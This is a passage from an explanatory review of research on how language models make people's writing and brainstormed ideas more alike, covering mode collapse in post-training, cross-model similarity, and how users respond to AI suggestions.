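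Cultural detail can disappear when people write with AI, as in descriptions of Diwali, the Indian festival of lights. One unaided writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honoring cows. A writer using AI mentioned lamps and fireworks, but the AI's suggestions added "joyous celebrations" and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any holiday. An unaided description of biryani, a rice dish, named the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an AI-assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Because different people wrote these texts, the pairs illustrate the change but can't be used to measure it.

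People's choice of topics changed less. GPT-4o's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, yet only five of the 36 Indians who used AI wrote about it (14%), compared with three of the 24 who didn't (13%). Its first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and three essays written with AI were about sushi, compared with none written without it. Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the Indians' essays with AI and 54% of those without. These numbers are too small to show a change in choices. But someone can reject Christmas, choose Diwali and then accept a description that could be about Christmas, and a count of the festivals people chose would miss the loss of cultural detail.

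### Arguments and conclusions

Padmakumar and He also tested whether people made the same points. They used a language model to summarize each essay as a list of about seven key points, then grouped points with similar wording. At one similarity cut-off, 5.9% of the points in essays written without AI duplicated another point, compared with 7.3% for GPT-3 and 12.3% for InstructGPT. The order was the same at the other cut-offs they tried and with an embedding-based measure. In a typical essay written with AI, about 40% of the key points came from the model, so writers were taking arguments from it as well as phrases.

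Writers who let AI do more of the work may reach a different conclusion. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They then split the second group into 28 people who had used the model for little or none of their text and 27 heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as arguing that money leads to happiness, that it doesn't, or neither.

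The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. The paper rounds this to 70% and at one point calls it a 70% change in stance. The figure is a relative increase, so if 20% of the essays without AI were neutral, about 34% of heavy users' essays would be. It does not mean that 70% of heavy users' essays were neutral, or that AI changed the stance of 70% of essays.

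An increase in neutral essays can raise or lower variety, depending on how many essays were neutral to begin with. Suppose that 50% of essays written without AI argue for a proposal, 30% argue against it and 20% do neither. Two essays picked at random then take different stances 62% of the time. If the neutral share grows to 34% and the other two shares shrink in proportion, the figure rises to 65%. If the neutral share starts at 40% instead, the same relative increase cuts the figure from 65% to 49%.

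The comparison also does not show that AI made people neutral. Access to the model was assigned at random, but heavy users chose to rely on it, and people with no strong view about money may have been readier to let it write. The questionnaire beforehand covered AI and writing habits, not money. Doshi and Hauser avoided this problem by keeping people in their assigned groups even if they ignored the AI. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied as people without AI. A separate question is whether writers' own opinions also change, as they can with an assistant designed to take one side.

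A second experiment avoids self-selection by comparing how people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, a group of 86 students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved further and mostly in the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used 57% to 90% more adjectives. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

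This is again mainly evidence of a common shift. If every essay moved the same distance in the same direction, they would be as far apart as before. The first experiment gives better evidence of homogenization because the heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster on a similar map, although the method used to make that map does not reliably preserve distances.

Professional writing shows a shift in emphasis too. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews from a 2026 machine learning conference. Both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, and a detector had classified one as human and the other as AI-generated. The AI reviews commented on reproducibility more than twice as often, while the human reviews paid more attention to clarity. The AI reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. Two reviewers who both use AI may therefore notice much the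 same things, but a human review and an AI review together could cover more than two human reviews.

### When meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues found that models make writing styles more similar "without changing the overall meaning", according to the publisher's summary of their study (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). But Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models consistently change the meaning of people's writing. The two studies gave models different tasks and measured meaning in different ways.

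| | Sourati and colleagues: rewriting | Abdulhai and colleagues: editing | Abdulhai and colleagues: free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Rephrased or polished finished texts | Corrected, revised, completed or expanded drafts | Whatever the writer asked |
| What the result was compared with | The original text | The draft and the student's own revision | Essays by people without AI |
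| Measure of meaning | Embedding of the whole text | Embedding of the whole text | Stance, judged by GPT-4o |
| Finding | 87% of similarities above 0.95 | Larger shifts than in students' revisions | 68.9% higher share of neutral essays among heavy users |

How much a model changes an essay depends heavily on what it is asked to do. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for grammar corrections without giving the model the expert's comments, the essays shifted by 0.039 with Gemini and 0.051 with GPT-5 mini. When they asked for "minimal edits", the shifts were 0.347 and 0.240, about five to nine times as large. But for minimal edits they told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, a much bigger job than the name suggests.

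Adding the expert's comments roughly tripled the shift from grammar corrections on a second embedding model, from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Some comments concerned claims and evidence, so the models were probably following advice to change the content. In the free-use experiment, the results also depended on how much people relied on AI, and light users' essays stayed close to those written without it.

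Even a light edit can reverse a claim, and the reversal may barely change a whole-text embedding. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. When asked to fix the grammar, Claude wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but it still concluded that America was not ready and dropped the "perhaps". Like the contradictory answers about linear graphs, the two versions could easily score as near-identical. A similarity above 0.95 is good evidence that the topic is unchanged, but weaker evidence that the claim is.

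Sourati and colleagues compared each rewritten text with its own original, so their 87% figure for preserved meaning doesn't measure whether different people's texts became more similar in meaning. Padmakumar and He compared writers with one another by counting duplicate key points. By that measure, people who wrote with a post-trained model made the same arguments as one another more often.

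## Why models give different people similar suggestions

When many people ask a model for an idea, each reply is a separate draw from the model's learned probabilities. If those probabilities are concentrated on a few answers, two people are likely to get the same suggestion. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model gives a few typical answers although many good ones exist (the mode is the most likely value). Most of the evidence points to post-training as the main cause, though researchers disagree about which part of it is responsible. The raw text that models learn from and the way they select words also contribute.

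### What raw text supplies

A base model, which has learned only from raw text, already prefers some answers to others. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times per model. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of answers.

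Parikh then checked how four base models ranked the six or so most common answers in each category. The models put the overall most common answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. So models already share many top answers before post-training.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain these favorites. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only four of the 828 vegetables named. If models chose among the same answers in proportion to each word's frequency in text, the favorite would make up 12% of answers on average, but it made up 63%. How often a word is used as the example of its category may matter more, and word counts don't measure that.

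### Ratings that favor the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace mode collapse to the people who rate answers during post-training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, an answer earns credit for being typical as well as for being good. Zhang and colleagues write the reward, the score that training tries to raise, as

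r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y).

Here y is an answer, u(y) is its true usefulness, p(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias.

Training for reward alone could push the model into text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q(y) is the new probability of an answer, training tries to maximize

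J = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution is

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best because J can be rewritten as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*.

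The last step is to put the biased reward into this solution. Since exp(α log p(y)/β) equals p(y) raised to the power α/β, the result is

q*(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so their new probabilities are the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled. Any positive bias makes γ greater than one, which shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones.

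Suppose people ask for ways to raise money for a school library, and four answers are equally good. If the bias is twice the penalty, γ is 3.

| | Book sale | Bake sale | Sponsored read | Auction | Chance that two users get the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Cubed | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.001 | |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

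The chance that two people get the same suggestion is the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible suggestion. No rater thought the auction was a worse idea, but the share of replies suggesting it drops from one in ten to one in a hundred.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

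This is good evidence that raters favor typical text, but equally correct answers may still differ in quality. Clear writing is both easier to predict and more helpful, so part of the estimated preference for typical text may reflect a sensible preference for clarity.

The estimate also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because *Verbalized Sampling* measures typicality in the ratings as the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer. If the bias depends on the average, the exponent for an answer of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1 (a β chosen only for illustration), the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer but 1.06 for a 100-token answer. The sharpening could therefore be strong for a name or a title and slight for a long essay.

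### Small differences in score

Collapse can also happen without any preference for the familiar. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the same solution to compare two answers:

q*(y₁) / q*(y₂) = [p(y₁) / p(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β).

If both answers earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the base model. The four fundraising ideas would keep their probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But a weak penalty greatly magnifies any difference in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely, one that scores 0.1 higher ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Training pushes the model toward this optimum, though it may stop well short of it.

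*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. An answer that no user will ever see, with a probability of 10⁻⁴³, meets that condition, so the proof is compatible with models giving different people similar suggestions.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to training models to maximize average reward. The average is highest when a model gives all the probability to the top-scoring answer, and the KL penalty reduces this tendency without removing it.

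People can't rate every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to predict the ratings. Its predictions contain errors, so equally good answers can get different scores. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward models' scores correlated less with people's ratings among answers of similar quality. Some of this decline is inevitable, because correlations shrink when ratings vary little. Still, even a small scoring error is enough for the mechanism GX-Chen and colleagues describe.

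The two explanations differ on which answer becomes most common. A bias toward typical text makes the base model's most likely answer even more likely, whereas a scoring error can promote any answer, including an odd one. In both cases, everyone who uses the model tends to get the same answer.

### The stage at which variety falls

Both explanations concern the part of post-training that uses ratings or rewards, and some evidence suggests that variety is lost there. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarizes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, preserved variety, but direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reduced it. After post-training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA got answers that all meant the same thing. But TruthfulQA's questions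 are factual, so it may be right for the answers to agree.

Parikh found the largest change earlier in training. Three openly published series of models include a copy saved after each stage of training, and Parikh asked each copy all 96 one-word questions 20 times. The table shows how often the copies' answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Training completed | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
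|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text only | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| DPO | 58% | 43% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

In the largest model, the spread of answers in a category was equivalent to about nine equally common answers before fine-tuning and between two and three after. Part of this drop probably comes from the model learning to answer at all, because base models often continue a prompt instead of replying to it. Fine-tuning didn't change how often this model ranked the overall favorite first among the leading candidates (68% before and after). It mainly moved probability onto a word that the model already ranked highly.

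"Serendipity" is an exception that the typicality account can't explain. The largest base model never produced it in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after fine-tuning the model chose it 14% of the time, more often than any other word. Raising a tiny probability to a power above one, as the account proposes, would have made it even smaller. Only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples contain the word. In some of them, a simulated random-word tool returns it more often than any other word, although Parikh doesn't show that these examples caused the change. Later training with DPO and reinforcement learning reduced its share to 2%.

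The length of the answers may explain some of the disagreement about training stages. A one-word answer shows only which option the model prefers, and fine-tuning seems to settle much of that preference, but longer answers can continue to converge afterward. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, whole answers from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 moved closer together after fine-tuning. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also cites research in which collapse worsened at every stage of post-training. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, only the post-trained model made essays significantly more alike.

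How much a model's answers collapse also depends on the developer's choices. Two DeepSeek models in the census were built on the same base model, but one gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories and the other in only seven.

### Choosing words from the probabilities

When a model picks a word, the sampling temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If each fundraising idea were a single word, a temperature of 3 would exactly undo the cubing and restore the base model's variety. But answers contain many words, and a high temperature makes unsuitable words more likely at every step, so the text tends to become incoherent before the ideas become varied.

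Many systems also discard unlikely words. When a setting called top-p is 0.9, the model keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their probabilities add up to at least 0.9. In the example, the book sale and the bake sale already add up to 0.91, so the model drops the other two ideas. The chance that two users get the same answer rises from 0.49 to 0.58.

Post-training has usually removed most of the variety before a model draws a word. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models can correctly describe a spread of outcomes but fail to reproduce it when asked for one outcome at a time. A model might correctly describe a coin as landing heads half the time and still answer "heads" almost every time it is asked to flip one. This skew is already present in the probabilities the model draws from.

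Settings may also give users less control than they appear to. Parikh requested a temperature of zero, which should make a model repeat its most likely answer, but for 47 of the 105 models the answers varied as much as before. Reasoning before answering had a clearer effect. Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Their answers were typically about one and a half times as common among other models' answers with reasoning on as with it off.

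### Agreement between companies

Sharpening explains why one model repeats itself, but it makes two models' suggestions more alike only if their base models already give high probabilities to similar ideas. Suppose a second company's base model gives the four fundraising ideas probabilities of 0.35, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Before post-training, two people, one using each model, would get the same idea 28.5% of the time. If both companies' training cubes the probabilities, this rises to about 44%. If the second base model instead ranked the ideas in the opposite order, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the same training would lower the chance of a match from 20% to about 6%.

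Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, tested how alike models are by giving 22 models and 102 people three creativity tests: listing unusual uses for an object, writing a chain of associated words, and naming ten unrelated nouns. For the statistical comparisons, they used seven models, each from a different company. The scores below are average distances between the embeddings of two respondents' answers, so a lower score means more similar answers.

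| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Unusual uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated nouns | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers were about as original as people's on average, so dullness alone doesn't explain why they resembled each other. Some of the similarity comes from sentence structure. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word answers on the unusual uses task, the gap in similarity between models and people halved, but it was still large (d = 1.1).

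Choosing a model from another company may add little variety. On a longer list of objects, the average distance was 0.445 between models from different companies and 0.441 between five versions of Meta's Llama. With so few models, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

Wenger, quoted by Duke University, says commercial models give similar answers because they all learn from the same data, the whole internet, and have the same goal. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may also train models on text written by other models, but they leave the cause open. The shared-data explanation is consistent with Parikh's finding that base models already have many of the same most common answers. Models also often give the same second most common answer. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. Someone who asks a second model for a less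 obvious idea may therefore just get the next most common one.

### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested. Their main results focus on 25 models. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page.

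In their best-known example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers formed two groups, a larger one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. In a September 2026 reevaluation, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the map is misleading because two dimensions capture only 25% to 41% of the variation in their own data. Their clustering methods found more than two groups.

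They also had a language model label what each answer compared time to, and found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Of 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver, which was less common than both the sculptor and the pickpocket. Some answers used several comparisons. Of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving.

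This corrects the description but doesn't weaken the case for convergence on this prompt, because many of the rare metaphors came from a few models that listed several options. Among the 617 answers that chose one metaphor, 85.1% used the river, and the overall variety was equivalent to fewer than two equally common metaphors. A stronger objection is that time was an unusually favorable example for showing convergence. Of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, it produced the least variety within each model.

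Their second objection is to using unrelated prompts as the baseline, because the excess similarity shrinks but doesn't disappear under their stricter comparison. Another measure had no baseline. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from an average of about eight of the 25 models. About 22 models would appear if the choice of model made no difference to the answer, and only one would if every model were distinct. Eight is closer to the result for distinct models, but nobody knows what the number would be for 25 varied writers.

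The most important gap in the evidence is the lack of human answers to compare with the models' answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that uses the metaphor constantly might be copying human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they didn't use them as a baseline. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish an "Artificial Hivemind", but they don't claim that models are diverse. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version they quote. It describes two "visually prominent regions" and says that the random pairs are not a matched baseline.

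### Human answers to the same prompts

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) compared how similar models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. The study used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages, and collected about three answers per prompt from different volunteers and 50 from each of 23 openly available models. The average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque.

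This largely resolves the objection about the human baseline for repeated answers from one model, which is what many people get when they use the same chatbot. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap. The gap also appeared with two other embedding models and with a measure that counted shared strings of letters.

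The comparison between different models is weaker. Davey and colleagues ran it with only one embedding model and didn't repeat it with shortened answers. The average of 0.750 is not far above the roughly 0.7 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas, using the same embedding model but other prompts. Shared style could account for much of the gap between models and people. Davey and colleagues also didn't collect human metaphors about time or test the proprietary models that many people use.

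Basque was the exception, with the smallest gap between models and people on every measure. Models generally repeated themselves more in languages they translated well. Some weak models produced nonsense, which embedding-based measures score as varied, but the pattern remained after Davey and colleagues removed the cases where models often failed to answer in the right language. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that better language skills may not bring more variety.

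Parikh's census avoids the problem of style by counting exact matches between single words. For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first item on lists that US undergraduates had written around 2004, well before chatbots. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of the students'. At least for these simple choices, models don't just reproduce how often people give each answer.

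The two groups did different tasks, since the students were listing as many examples as they could. Students at American universities are also probably less varied than people in general, so a broader sample would probably make the gap larger. Countries were the clearest exception. 66% of the students listed the United States first, while the models named it only twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across Japan, France and Canada.

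## What a suggestion does to the person who reads it

A model can give a thousand people the same idea, but their own ideas grow more alike only if they use that idea or start thinking along the same lines. Whether they do depends on how they word the request, how they react to the first suggestions, whether they write their own ideas or accept the model's, and when they stop looking, each of which can narrow or widen their search.

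### Wording the request

Many people begin by giving the model the task word for word. For *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski watched 36 people over video calls as they brainstormed with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun to play with and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Thirty-one people (86%) pasted the question into ChatGPT. When users send identical requests, any variety in the replies has to come from the model.

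People put more of their own thinking into later prompts. Twenty-six people (72%) followed up by adding context, asking narrower questions or requesting more ideas. Some asked ChatGPT to answer as an athlete or a scientist, or to design the toy for a dog. People who sent more prompts had more ideas and more unusual ones, although they may have been more interested in the task. But sending more prompts or unusual ones had no detectable effect on how similar people's ideas were. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

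Mikeda (2026), in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, suggests why people start with such general requests. A model answers even a vague question fluently, so users have little reason to work out what they particularly want, and an unusual aim takes effort to describe. A parent who asks for ways to raise money for a school library gets a usable list without mentioning that the school is beside a fishing harbor, a detail that might have led to ideas few other schools would get. Mikeda's paper is theoretical and has no data of its own, but its account fits what Anderson and colleagues observed.

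### Reading the first suggestions

Once people have seen an example, they tend to produce ideas that resemble it. Jansson and Smith described this tendency, called fixation, in *Design Fixation* (1991). They gave engineering students design problems, such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some students a sample solution. Those who saw the sample included more of its features in their designs than those who didn't, even features the instructions ruled out, such as the sample cup's straw.

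Kohn and Smith (2011), in *Collaborative Fixation*, found a similar effect in groups. People who exchanged ideas while brainstorming covered fewer kinds of ideas than the same number of people working separately, and they tended to stay with the kinds others had already raised. A common explanation is that a recent example comes to people's minds more easily than an idea they have to search their memory for.

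Other people's ideas can also have the opposite effect. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* (2025) describes cognitive stimulation, in which seeing someone else's ideas leads people to think of more or better ones. It can free people from cognitive inertia, the habit of following a single train of thought, which is common when people brainstorm alone. If the parent has listed a book sale, a cake sale and a plant sale, reading "sponsored read" might prompt the idea of a sponsored swim, or of asking a local company to pay for a shelf.

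Whether stimulation or fixation dominates depends on the person and the suggestions. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* summarizes earlier research in which stimulation required people to pay attention to others' ideas, and its effect depended on how many ideas they saw and how closely related those ideas were. Stimulation therefore seems more likely when someone has run out of ideas and the suggestions introduce kinds of answers they hadn't considered. Fixation seems more likely when similar suggestions arrive before the person has thought of anything. Anderson and colleagues add that a suggestion may discourage people from looking for alternatives if it already looks complete.

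Even if stimulation is the stronger effect for every individual, the group can lose variety. If a hundred parents all read "sponsored read" and start thinking about sponsorship, each has a longer list, but the lists share a new theme. Stimulation makes the group's ideas more varied only if people see different suggestions or take the same one in different directions.

This may be why AI ideas made the work more varied in the experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, where participants read them alongside a changing set of human ideas. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) also found that mixed groups of people and AI systems performed best and still made highly varied guesses. Both the people and the AI systems searched differently in mixed groups than in groups of their own kind. Neither study had one person working alone with one model's list.

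### Writing ideas or accepting them

A person brainstorming with a model has to keep choosing whether to think of another idea or ask for one. *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* tested how having this choice affects people's own contribution. Its 75 participants used an app that either let them request ideas from a model or gave them no help. Together, person and model produced more ideas in more categories than people working alone, and the ideas were more novel and more valuable.

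The advantage disappeared when the researchers counted only the ideas people wrote themselves, and people with the model may have written fewer of these than people working alone. If the suggestions had worked mainly by stimulating people's thinking, people's own ideas should have improved. Stimulation could still have occurred if the time spent reading and reduced effort canceled out its benefit.

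Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for trying less hard because others are sharing the work. In a human group, loafing leaves more for everyone else to do, but extra work doesn't burden a model. Some researchers therefore use the term "smart loafing" for letting an AI system do work to save mental effort. In the experiment, participants with and without the model reported similar levels of mental load, so there is little sign that those who used it saved any effort.

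People rarely accept everything a model offers. Of the 36 people Anderson and colleagues watched, 15 mainly pasted ideas from ChatGPT, but only one pasted an entire reply unchanged. Another 14 mixed pasted ideas with edited ones and their own, and six only paraphrased ChatGPT's ideas or took inspiration from them. This selection can preserve some variety if people choose differently from one another, but not much if the lists they choose from are short and alike.

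In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues found that people can also resist a model's ideas. They asked 460 people for creative uses for everyday objects, with two minutes per object. Some participants saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and some had no help. The AI's ideas scored nearly half a point higher for originality than the ideas of the people who saw them, on a five-point scale. Yet these participants submitted, on average, almost two fewer ideas than they had been shown, so many of them can't have copied the whole list. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to think of their own ideas.

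Collective diversity was about the same in all three conditions while the help was on screen. This is one of the clearer null results in the literature, but the setup made overlap less likely than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers drew each participant's seven ideas at random from a pool of 20, so two people looking at the same object often saw different lists. They also told participants to be creative, even at the cost of being silly, and didn't offer them a finished answer to approve.

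People may edit less when the model does more of the work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank. Teams with an AI agent made 50% more ads per worker and wrote better text, though human teams produced better images. People working with AI delegated 17% more and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text, and their teams' ads were more alike. Fewer edits could explain some of the similarity, since editing is one way people make a shared draft their own.

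### Longer lists that overlap

Because each participant listed many ideas, Anderson and colleagues could measure variety within one person's list separately from variety between people. Participants had eight minutes for each of four tasks, two with ChatGPT and two with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the musician Brian Eno and the artist Peter Schmidt. The cards give general advice for creative work, such as "Turn it upside down". The researchers excluded three people who didn't follow the instructions, which left 33.

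| Average | With the cards | With ChatGPT | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 7.32 | 8.39 | Yes |
| Categories covered | 6.77 | 8.58 | Yes |
| Ideas that no one else had | 0.97 | 0.74 | No |
| Distance from the person's own average idea | 0.66 | 0.65 | No |
| Distance from the whole group's average idea | 0.28 | 0.24 | Yes |

The two distances use different reference points, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. With ChatGPT, each person covered 27% more categories, and their own ideas were about as far apart as before. But different people's ideas were closer together, with a standardized effect of 0.47. The school library example shows the same pattern.

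The growth in individual range may be smaller than 27%. About half of it came from ChatGPT users having more ideas, and the rest came from each idea covering more categories (1.02 with ChatGPT and 0.92 with the cards). Coders could place one idea in several categories, and ChatGPT users' ideas were also longer, so a longer idea may have counted in more than one category.

The fall in collective diversity is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.07, so it barely excludes zero. The study has no unaided group, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made ideas more alike or the cards made them more varied. Experiments that did include unaided groups, such as Doshi and Hauser's, make the first explanation more likely.

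Anderson and colleagues conclude that fixation didn't cause the overlap. If ChatGPT had fixed people on a few ideas, each person's list should have become narrower, and it didn't. They think the overlap arose because ChatGPT gave similar ideas to different people. This is a reasonable reading, but people's lists included ideas they had pasted from ChatGPT, which weakens the test. Someone could have been unable to think beyond ChatGPT's suggestions and still had a varied list because the suggestions were varied. To test for fixation, researchers would need to score people's own ideas separately, as *Brainstorming with a Generative Language Model* did for quality.

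The result for the cards is surprising because everyone used the same small deck, which Anderson and colleagues had thought might make people's ideas more alike than ChatGPT's replies would. They explain the result by inferential distance, which is how much a person has to work out to turn a suggestion into an answer. A card that says to turn something upside down might lead one person to a toy that changes its expression and another to a toy that children repair. A suggestion to add a voice box is already an answer, so it leaves less room for each person's experience to shape the outcome.

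Participants' sense of their own contribution fits this explanation. They credited themselves with 64% of the responsibility for their ideas when using the cards and 48% when using ChatGPT. Ten people described the cards as harder to use but more rewarding.

### Stopping, and why the overlap stays hidden

A good first suggestion gives people a reason to stop looking. Mikeda argues that this is sensible for each user, since further search takes time and may not produce anything better. The parent needs only one fundraising plan, and a book sale will do. But if the model gives most people the same first suggestion and they stop there, other good ideas go unexplored.

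People can correct for repetition when they see it. Anderson and colleagues suggest that each participant's list stayed varied because people could look over their own ideas and keep adding until they were satisfied. Three participants complained that ChatGPT repeated itself. But no one could see other people's lists, so they couldn't correct for ideas that were repeated across them. The nine people who separately called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle" each saw the name once, so it probably looked original to them.

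Mikeda also sees a problem in which skills people practice. Regular users get better at predicting what a model will do and steering its output, because they see the results at once. They get little practice at judging whether someone else would have received much the same answer, because nothing in a chat window prompts them to ask. A polished reply can therefore pass every check the user makes and still be nearly identical to the one a stranger received.

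Mikeda considers the objection that models' tendencies alone explain the overlap, and replies that this doesn't explain why users don't notice the overlap and steer away from it. A lack of information may be enough to explain that, since even someone with excellent judgement can't tell from one reply how many other people got it. An experiment could test this by showing people what the model had given others. If their ideas then moved apart, the main problem would be a lack of information. If not, they might lack the skill to find alternatives or a reason to look for them.

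People using AI may have little reason to look for less common ideas, because variety benefits the group more than the person who supplies it. Mikeda compares collective diversity to a shared resource that people deplete when each does what suits them. A user who knows that an idea is common may still choose it if it is good enough for their purpose.

### A person in place of the model

Most experiments compare people using AI with people working alone, but a chatbot also takes the place of a colleague. Lai, Beaty and colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI partner, according to McAuliffe's interview with two of the researchers (*Q&A*, 2026). Partners took turns listing unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a fork, and wrote stories together. *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, a preprint describing a study with the same tasks and group sizes,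 identifies the AI as GPT-4o and reports that the researchers registered their plans in advance.

Pairs with an AI partner came up with about 12 uses per object, compared with about 10 for human pairs. The AI's ideas were also longer (about 13 words compared with three) and at first appeared more original, but this difference in originality disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

The human pairs' ideas were more varied. This remained true when the researchers left out the partner's ideas and compared only what the participants had written. Ideas moved further apart over time in both conditions, but more so in the human pairs. Beaty suggests that people draw on their own particular experiences, while a model tends to produce predictable ideas. Lai offers another possibility, that participants were less engaged when their partner was an AI.

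Part of the difference may come from the study's design, because the 72 people who worked with AI all had the same model as a partner, while each human pair brought together two different people. People with the same partner would tend to end up with more similar ideas across the group, even if they responded to an AI's ideas the same way they responded to a human's. Sharing a partner wouldn't explain why ideas also differed more within the human pairs. Anderson and colleagues found no such difference within people's lists, but they compared ChatGPT with cards, which can't take turns or respond.

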